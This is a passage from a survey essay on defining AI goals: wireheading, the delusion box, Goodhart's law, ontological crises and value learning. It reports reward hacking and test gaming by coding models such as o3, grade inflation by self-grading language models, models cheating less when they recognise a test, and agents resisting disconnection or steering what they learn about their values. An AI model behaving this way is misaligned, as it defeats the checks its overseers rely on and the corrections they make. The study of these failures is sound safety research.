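Most earlier work treats the loss as the agent's chance of dying. The designer then has to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and must choose the zero point carefully. An agent whose rewards are all negative will seek its own death, because its reward after death is zero. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the loss as ignorance. On this view, the history will continue, but some hypotheses have stopped predicting how. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument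 that the loss tends to match a real chance of death.

If the loss is ignorance, the agent has a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing 20% among the possible continuations. The ordinary formula for expected utility needs a single distribution. The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s, works without one. For utilities that are never negative, it is

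∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

For each level b, we take the probability that the predictions guarantee for a utility of at least b, and then integrate these probabilities over all levels. Suppose A leads to a utility of 10, B leads to 4, and the worst possible continuation has a utility of 0. The predictions guarantee a probability of 0.8 for each level up to 4, and 0.5 for each level between 4 and 10. The integral is 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.2.

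We get the same number by giving the missing 20% to the worst continuation: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2. For the semimeasures in question, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest expected utility of any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it is a pessimist. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An alternative that goes back to Solomonoff is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the rest, which would give 6.2 / 0.8 = 7.75.

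One reason to use the Choquet integral anyway is that it reproduces AIXI's usual values. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, as long as zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative. The worst continuation is then an endless run of zero rewards, which has the same value as death.

The two readings give different values when the lowest possible reward is above zero. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the loss means death, always choosing action 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action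 1. The Choquet integral instead fills the missing part of the history with the worst reward that the environment offers, which is 1. Action 2 then gives at least 1 at every step and an extra 1 at every step the agent survives, for a total value of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent prefers the dangerous action. Choosing between the two readings is therefore part of choosing the agent's goal.

There may also be no best way to pursue a general utility function. Suppose an agent receives a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. With no discounting, it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. They prove that an optimal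 policy then exists. But the condition also excludes the goal of keeping the greenhouse above freezing for all time, if a frost in a million years would count as much as a frost tomorrow.

They also prove a result about lower semicomputable functions, which are those for which a program can produce a rising series of estimates that converges on the true value. If a continuous, non-negative utility function and the agent's predictions are lower semicomputable, so is the Choquet value of a policy. If the environment is also lower semicomputable, so is the value of the best policy. Under the death reading, the value may not be lower semicomputable, for instance when some rewards are negative. The practical gain is small, because a rising estimate doesn't show how far it is from the true value, and the known method for approximating AIXI needs only limit computability.

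### The delusion box

An agent with a utility function over histories no longer needs a gardener to send it scores, but its utility still depends on the thermometer reading, not the temperature. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such an agent would still wirehead by tampering with its inputs if it could.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, studies this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program for the box. The program converts the observation the world sends into the one the agent receives. At the start, it passes everything through unchanged.

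Consider a reward maximiser whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because even if there is no box, honest work can't earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

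P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the greenhouse machine earns r̄ = 0.6 on average, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.8, the box is worth at least 0.8 and honest work at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. A machine that earns 0.95 has a threshold of about 0.95. Better performance delays the delusion, but the machine can test the box and become almost certain that it exists, so for any r̄ below 1 it eventually chooses the box.

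Replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the goal is defined in terms of observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal without the box, but three observations are enough to show success. Using the box is then worth more than P × 2⁻³, and reaching the goal without it is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/128. An agent that gets utility for predicting its observations correctly will also use the box, to give itself observations that are trivial to predict.

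The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. Its utility comes from observations that eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and the box would hide the outside world, which the agent has most to learn from. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently. But an agent that seeks surprises has no reason to keep a greenhouse at a steady, warm temperature.

Ring and Orseau point out that a reward maximiser can delude itself by overwriting only its reward. It keeps its other senses and its ability to reason, and can use both to stay alive. Hutter, by contrast, guesses that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because it would die and lose its future rewards. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which gives the agent a reason to protect itself. In a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like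 an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact, because its reward is fixed at 1 for as long as it survives. This case allows only two possible programs for the agent and lets true information about the world reach it alongside the false reward. Ring and Orseau also present most of their results as arguments rather than theorems. Still, the case suggests that a deluded machine may not be harmless, since it would have a reason to resist anyone who might disconnect the delusion box.

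### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested a simple form of this problem. Developers increasingly have models evaluate their own outputs during training, which could give a model some control over its own reward. Africa and Ting first prove a lemma for the extreme case, in which the agent can always take an action that sets its measured reward to the maximum of 1, while honest work can earn at most some lower amount r. Each step of honest work then earns at least 1 − r less than tampering would, so tampering is optimal however much the agent discounts the future.

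In their experiment they trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks:

- deciding whether a film review is positive or negative
- single-digit arithmetic
- summarising a news article in one sentence, scored by a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In Control, the model answered and its reward was the true score. In Honest, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's grade was its reward. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward, not from self-grading itself.

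The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama graded itself for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so more than half of the inflation appeared even when the grade earned no reward. Africa and Ting attribute that part to overconfidence. For film reviews, inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20. In Honest, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

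The training method explains much of this without assuming that the models wanted reward. It makes an output more likely when an above-average reward follows it. In Selfgrade, a high grade brings a high reward whatever the summary is like, so training reinforces giving high grades and provides almost no information about how to summarise. A model can still learn a task while learning to inflate its grades, as Mistral did when it reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic.

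The experiment confirms that when a model controls its reward channel, the reward can stop tracking performance on the task within a few hundred rounds. But writing a high number is about the easiest form of tampering possible, and the experimenters built the opportunity into the task, so the result gives little indication of whether a model would look for a less obvious channel. Africa and Ting also warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

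### Computing utility on a learned model

People often care about things they can't currently observe. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from his mental model rather than from what he sees or hears. A delusion that hid their condition from him would make it harder to look after them. He proposes a two-step method for building agents that likewise base their judgments on a model.

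The agent begins by inferring a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It picks the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce this history and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short programs. Unlike AIXI's programs, q may involve chance. The agent then computes utility from the states inside the model:

u(h) = the sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

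Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent never knows the true state, so it averages over what the state might be, given everything it has seen and done.

Hibbard analyzes an environment with a true-or-false variable s, which takes a random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent observes s directly unless it switches on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it observes. Its utility is 1 when its guess from the previous step matches s, and 0 otherwise. With the box off, the agent can predict s on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent leaves the box off because with it on, it would lose track of s and be right only half the time, for an average of 0.5.

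If the utility function had compared the guess with the observation instead of with s, the agent could have programmed the box to match its guess every time and scored 1. The two functions give the same value at every step while the box is off. The agent would switch the box on under the observation-based function but leave it off under the one based on s, because in its model the box changes the observation without changing s.

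Hibbard argues that an agent generally needs accurate beliefs about the world to make the world match its goal, and undistorted observations to keep those beliefs accurate. He supports this with two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He notes an exception for an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic environment, which can predict everything without observing it and so loses nothing by blinding itself.

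An agent might also get around the remedy by rewriting its utility function to be easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent will not do this, because it would judge the rewrite by its present function and find no improvement. One assumption is that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption when they study survival.

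The designer has to specify which part of the agent's model the utility function is about before the agent has learned that model. This is easy in chess, where the designer can write the whole model in advance, and impossible when nothing is known about the environment. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. The designer can supply a specification, such as text, images or measurements, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. For a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent would have to find Smith in its model and then the part that represents his health. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms will exist and does not describe them, although finding one particular human in a model is itself a hard problem.

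Even in a tiny world, a specification can fail to match exactly one variable in the learned model. In Hibbard's other example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". This works because the learned model has exactly one such variable. If it had two, the specification would be ambiguous, and if it had none, the agent would have no goal. The agent could then keep exploring in case a better model contained a match. The designer also needs a rule for when the agent has learned enough to stop exploring and start acting on its utility function.

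*Ontology identification*, an entry on the same AI alignment website as the account of approval-directed agents, isolates this difficulty with an agent that has to make as much diamond as possible. The agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals, and its goal is diamond because people can define diamond precisely, unlike human values. The designer may know that diamond is carbon in a certain arrangement, but nobody knows in advance whether the agent's best model of the world will include atoms, or in what form.

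### When the world model changes

Even a perfect match can fail later, if the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal no longer has a definite meaning. This is called an ontological crisis. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It now has a better model but no way to calculate its utility.

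AIXI avoids such crises because its goal depends only on its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. This keeps the goal well defined, but it also exposes the agent to the delusion box. De Blanc thinks this is a bad tradeoff, since designers care about what happens in the world and a reward is only a proxy for it.

De Blanc instead translates the utility function. He looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with a probability for each. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. A second map goes from the old model to the new. De Blanc chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there and translate the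 result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. He measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and a computer searches for the maps that minimize the total.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map that the search found in ten runs was this one, with the squares numbered from the left:

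| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end maps to the old right end, so it has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0. The agent walks to the end of the corridor, as most people would expect.

The result depends on the goal being at an end, where the sensors give a distinctive signal. Suppose the goal had been old square 3 instead. New square 4 would then have a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of 0.496, so the agent would stand on new square 4, one step from the right end. That is correct if the designer chose old square 3 because it was next to the right end, but if the designer chose it because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should stand on new square 3. The old utility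 function does not record the designer's reason, and the method has no way to obtain it.

The middle square shows another kind of arbitrariness. If old square 2 had a utility of 10 because it held something useful, and old square 3 had −10 because it was dangerous, the new middle square would get 0.503 × 10 − 0.496 × 10 = 0.07. The agent would treat the square as almost neutral because the corridor is nearly symmetrical, although nothing about the world suggests that the square is neutral. De Blanc's search also found several different maps, each better than any small variation on it, so a less thorough search could have left the agent with a different goal.

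A finer model can also contain distinctions that the old utility function didn't cover. If two new states lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, the method has no basis for giving them different utilities. For example, a greenhouse machine's new model might distinguish healthy plants from plants with an infection that its sensors can't detect. If "healthy" was the nearest state to both in the old model, both would get the same utility, however much the gardener cares about the difference.

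De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is impractical to compute for large ones. He offers it to show that agents need a definite procedure for these crises, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

*Natural Latents* (2025) studies when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observable part of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Such agents can have entirely different internal structures, so one agent's concepts may not correspond to anything in the other's. The paper proves that, under simple conditions, one agent's hidden variables must be a function of the other's, and that this holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. It also cites evidence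 that concepts often do converge. People understand one another's words, and neural networks appear to contain representations of many human concepts.

The theorem helps a designer whose utility function refers to a concept that meets the conditions, because that concept can be translated into a later model that makes the same predictions. It does not show that the things people value are concepts of this kind. Temperature may well meet the conditions while something like a person's wellbeing does not, and then only the part of the goal that concerns temperature is guaranteed to translate.

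## Writing the utility function by hand

A designer who wants the utility function to be about the world can try to write it out. They list what matters, choose a measure for each item, weight each measure, and ask what the highest-scoring world would look like. The last step is easy to skip because a function can give sensible scores to every familiar world. But a powerful optimiser will also consider unfamiliar worlds and aim for the highest score it can reach, so the designer needs to examine the maximum.

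Muehlhauser and Helm apply this test to moral theories, which philosophers have spent centuries refining. They imagine a Golem Genie, an unstoppable being that enforces whatever principles we give it throughout the universe. It is powerful enough to use methods nobody would expect, and it follows the principles literally, without common sense to fill the gaps. The results are bad for each approach they try:

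- Maximise pleasure: the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. If "pleasure" refers to activity in human brains, the genie could instead alter our brains so that lying still on the ground feels as good as anything can.
- Minimise human suffering: it painlessly kills everyone.
- Satisfy human desires: it rewires people to want something easy, such as lying on the ground. This also ends conflicts between one person's desires and another's.
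- Follow rules: "do not harm humans" needs a definition of harm, and defining harm as pain leads back to the problems with pleasure. If the rules are separate from the machine's goal, they are obstacles that it has a reason to get around.

Muehlhauser and Helm admit they haven't shown that every moral theory fails. They leave many untested, including Kantian and virtue theories, and invite readers to try them. The test also relies on our disliking the result, and a committed hedonist might welcome a universe of tiny blissful minds. A designer who dislikes that universe learns that they value more than pleasure. They might never learn this from watching a weak system make people a little happier.

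### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four quantities. They compete for users' limited attention, so in the model, the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

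Suppose the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, and a system then raises the proxy step by step:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because of the squares, raising an attribute takes more from the others the higher it already is. A small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much at the start, but by seven times as much by the third row. Gaining the last 0.14 points of the proxy eliminates all the remaining diversity and well-being and lowers the true utility by 1.86. A designer who tested the feed only between the first two rows would have seen the proxy and the true utility rise together at every step.

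Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. Their assumptions are:

- The true utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous, increases with every attribute it includes, and omits at least one.
- A single continuous constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what it allows.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
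- The optimiser brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest achievable value, or increases it forever if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

The lowest value may be tolerable, as in the table, where the true utility never falls below 14.14. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For any level of true utility, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the true utility to or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that moving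 the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee this, given some technical conditions.

The most questionable assumption is the shared constraint, which implies that the optimiser can always turn a loss in one attribute into a gain in another. A chess program, for example, has no reason to make a distant village unhappy, because doing so wouldn't help it win more games. The assumption becomes more realistic as a system gains more ways to affect the world, because almost everything people value uses matter, energy, space or time that could be used for something else.

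Even after listing every attribute, the designer must still choose the weights. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give some weight to something useful only as a means. Suppose reaching the real goal is worth 100 points, but the agent must then spend 99 steps getting back into position, so pursuing the goal earns an average of 1 point per step. If the designer also gives 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's value, for each step spent holding a useful tool, the agent scores higher by holding the tool forever and never reaching the goal.

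### Noise and extrapolation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most for a handwritten utility function. The first is noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get good players on average, but the tallest candidate will usually not be the best. The second is extrapolation, in which the optimiser moves outside the range where the measure and the goal were related.

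Noise makes a high score less impressive than it looks, but it need not make optimisation harmful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the proxy M is the goal G plus an error. If G and the error both follow normal distributions, then for a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is 3/4. Plans that score above 20 are then worth about 15 on average, and plans that score above 40 about 30. Among the highest-scoring plans, the proxy becomes almost useless for telling which is better, yet the goal keeps rising as the threshold rises. A designer who knows the variances can correct for the noise by discounting every score by a quarter.

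Extrapolation is harder to correct, because the designer has no data from the range that the optimiser will reach. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a bug that gives it a score of 1,000, and every other plan scores below 100. If the designer checks a hundred plans, they will almost certainly miss the bug. An optimiser that searches ten million plans will almost certainly find one that exploits it and choose that plan.

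Whether such errors dominate depends on how common extreme ones are. An error is heavy-tailed if large values are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, plans with extremely high scores are on average no better than plans chosen without looking at the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

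### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from these results that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. Training never produces a model that meets its objective exactly, because model capacity, data and computing time are finite. The objective also never captures exactly what the developers want. If the resulting gap has a heavier tail than the goal, strong optimisation will eventually do harm. They think this is a plausible default, since human preferences leave so many ways for the gap to grow. Nobody can calculate in advance where the harm begins, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal. They add that capable systems tend to resist correction whatever their goals, so the harm may be irreversible. They therefore argue that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety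 margin, or restrict the capacity of their models.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from an unknown gap to a heavy-tailed one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source models that score text for use in training and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the researchers warn that future models may differ. The dependence between the error and the goal also matters. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and this dependence means that a lighter tail on the error makes the goal fall faster.

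Simulations also suggest that harm is common but not inevitable. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised proxies with increasing strength in small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, so this percentage is weak evidence about objectives that people write. They also derived a stopping point that provably avoids the fall if the designer knows a limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward.

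Nobody has such a limit for human preferences, so Maier and colleagues are right that the breaking point is unknown in the cases they care about. But the same ignorance makes it hard to decide where their own limit should go. If it is too high, harm occurs before optimisation reaches it, and if it is too low, developers give up benefits unnecessarily. Although the argument doesn't establish how much optimisation is too much, it is a good reason to leave a margin and to check the real goal often while mistakes are still reversible.

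### Current models and handwritten objectives

Software tests are handwritten objectives that AI developers use on a very large scale. During training, a coding model earns a reward if its program passes a set of tests, a proxy for correctness. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes many cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one, o3 was asked to write a fast program but wrote code that found and returned the answer the grader had already computed. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Unlike the Golem Genie, which takes its instructions literally,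 o3 could identify what the user meant and hacked anyway, as Soares had warned a machine might.

The evaluations give the model no reward, so METR takes the hacking as evidence of habits learned in training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, support this explanation. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and hacking rose by between 32% and 170%. The rise was much larger in coding tasks, which are common in this kind of training. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to hack it.

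Cheating rates vary greatly with the model and the test. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 did so 54% of the time on one set. METR (June 2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. METR also estimates how long humans would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

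Some newer models cheat far less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test with difficult or impossible tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

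A model that rarely looks for existing answers on one test may do so often on another. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks after removing every copy of the answers and blocking the internet. Nearly all of them searched for the answers anyway, but Claude Opus 4.8 essentially never did. However, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an audit of the same model on a public benchmark, which judged that the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions.

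Models may also behave better when they know that someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt models to cheat. In one environment, adding a sentence to the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, but they suggest that low rates in recognisable tests may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

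### Caps, penalties and conservative weights

A designer can cap the proxy, so that going above some level adds nothing to the score. Suppose the designer of the content feed happens to cap it at 10, its value at the best point in the table. The feed can also score 10 with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0, which has a true utility of only 10. The capped function gives both states the same score, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as a rule for sampling from the better actions. An optimiser that is unsure whether it has reached the cap also has a reason to keep using resources to make sure.

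Another remedy is a penalty for moving away from known behaviour. When developers train a language model to get high scores from a model of human approval, they commonly subtract from the score a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model's behaviour and the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces an answer with a spurious score of 1,000 once in a million times. If the new model produces it 1% of the time, the average score rises by about 10, and the divergence is about 0.08. Now suppose another answer has a spurious score of a million, and the original model produces it once in a trillion times. If the new model produces that answer once in 100,000 times, the average also rises by about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. The new model can therefore get a very high average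 score with almost no penalty while nearly all its answers stay the same.

Capping the score of each answer prevents this failure, but capping only the average score does not, because the model can reach that cap with rare hacks and otherwise stay close to the original.

The designer could instead penalize changes in anything the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay exactly as they were, and the proxy scores the others as the true utility would, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But this can make the system useless. At the start of the feed example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 available units. With both fixed, revenue and quality are already as high as they can jointly be, so the system can't reach the best point or improve anything. The designer also has to protect many attributes without having listed them.

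Developers can also penalise the hacks they detect. METR warns that this rewards undetected hacks, and suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring code instead of punishing the model for exploiting it.

Conservative weights protect against errors by preparing for the worst case, but a large weight on safety can't protect an attribute that is missing from the list. The designer has to consider every way the optimiser might treat the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the designer knows only that the machine will raise the proxy, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off at once. Karwowski and colleagues propose a milder version, which trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of a set of plausible reward functions. This helps only if the set includes a function close to the true one, and a larger set makes the agent more cautious.

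Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better results when the designer keeps revising the proxy. At each stage, the proxy should contain the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the feed, those are revenue and quality until all four attributes reach 5, and then the designer should stop. They prove that each stage brings a real improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. The machine must also not obstruct the revisions, and the designer must know at every stage which attributes matter most. People can often show which ones do through their choices, even when they can't write it down.

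## Learning the utility function from people

People who can't write down their utility function still give evidence about it whenever they make a choice, answer a question or correct a mistake. A value learner uses this evidence. Daniel Dewey, who defined such an agent in 2011, gave it a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which it updates as it acts and observes. It chooses the action a that maximises

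the sum over h of P(h | e, a) · [the sum over u of P(u | h) · u(h)]

Here e is the agent's history so far, h is a complete history that might follow, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* stresses that using P(u | h) means the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would hold if that future came about, not by the ones it holds now.

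The post's example is a drone that brings someone a sandwich. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 70% to a utility function that rewards delivery to the person's work and 30% to one that rewards delivery to their home. Delivery to the right place is worth 10, and to the wrong place 0. The drone can also phone first, but the delay reduces the value of a correct delivery to 9.

Fly to work: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

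Fly home: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

Phone first: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 9 = 9

The drone phones because it will then go to the right place whatever the answer is. If it were 95% sure that work was the right place, flying there would be worth 9.5, so it would go without phoning.

A value learner also has less reason than a reward maximiser to fake its evidence. If its owner calls an action "friendly", it treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make that evidence less informative. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 21*, this was one reply to the worry that an AI might torture someone into saying the word. The reply works only if the AI models the word as a consequence of an action being friendly. If it instead models the word as what makes an action friendly, forcing the owner to say it would make the action friendly in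 the AI's model. Both models fit the same training data, so the designer has to build in the right one. The candidate utility functions must also include an adequate one, because no evidence can raise the probability of a function that isn't among them.

### Motivated value selection

An agent that acts while still learning its values may try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection and illustrates it with an agent that can bake one cake or kill three people. The agent gives equal probability to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is right.

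A careless designer might have the agent judge its later actions by its present probabilities. If the agent asks, it will either bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 × 3, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's formula corrects this error by valuing the cake at 1 in the future where cake is the right goal and the deaths at 3 in the future where death is. Asking is then worth 2 on average.

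But suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, because the agent's probabilities stay at 50% until it hears the answer. So even with Dewey's formula, it kills three people without asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would instead give up some utility to make sure someone told it "cake".

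Armstrong's remedy is a condition on the agent's beliefs, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

the expected value of P(u) after a = P(u) now

A similar rule applies to ordinary beliefs. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already believe it. An agent that satisfies the condition and knows that the answer will be "cake" already gives cake a probability of 100%, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. It can still learn, since an answer may move a probability from 50% to either 0% or 100%, as long as both outcomes are equally likely.

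The condition fails when an answer combines values with facts. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right thing to make. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will learn which is easy before it acts. If it asks about its values, a reliable source will reply that the hard option is right. Cake and death are equally likely to be hard, so the average probabilities do not change. But the agent expects a utility of 1.5 without the reply and 1 with it, so it avoids hearing the reply. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "death is easy". He admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

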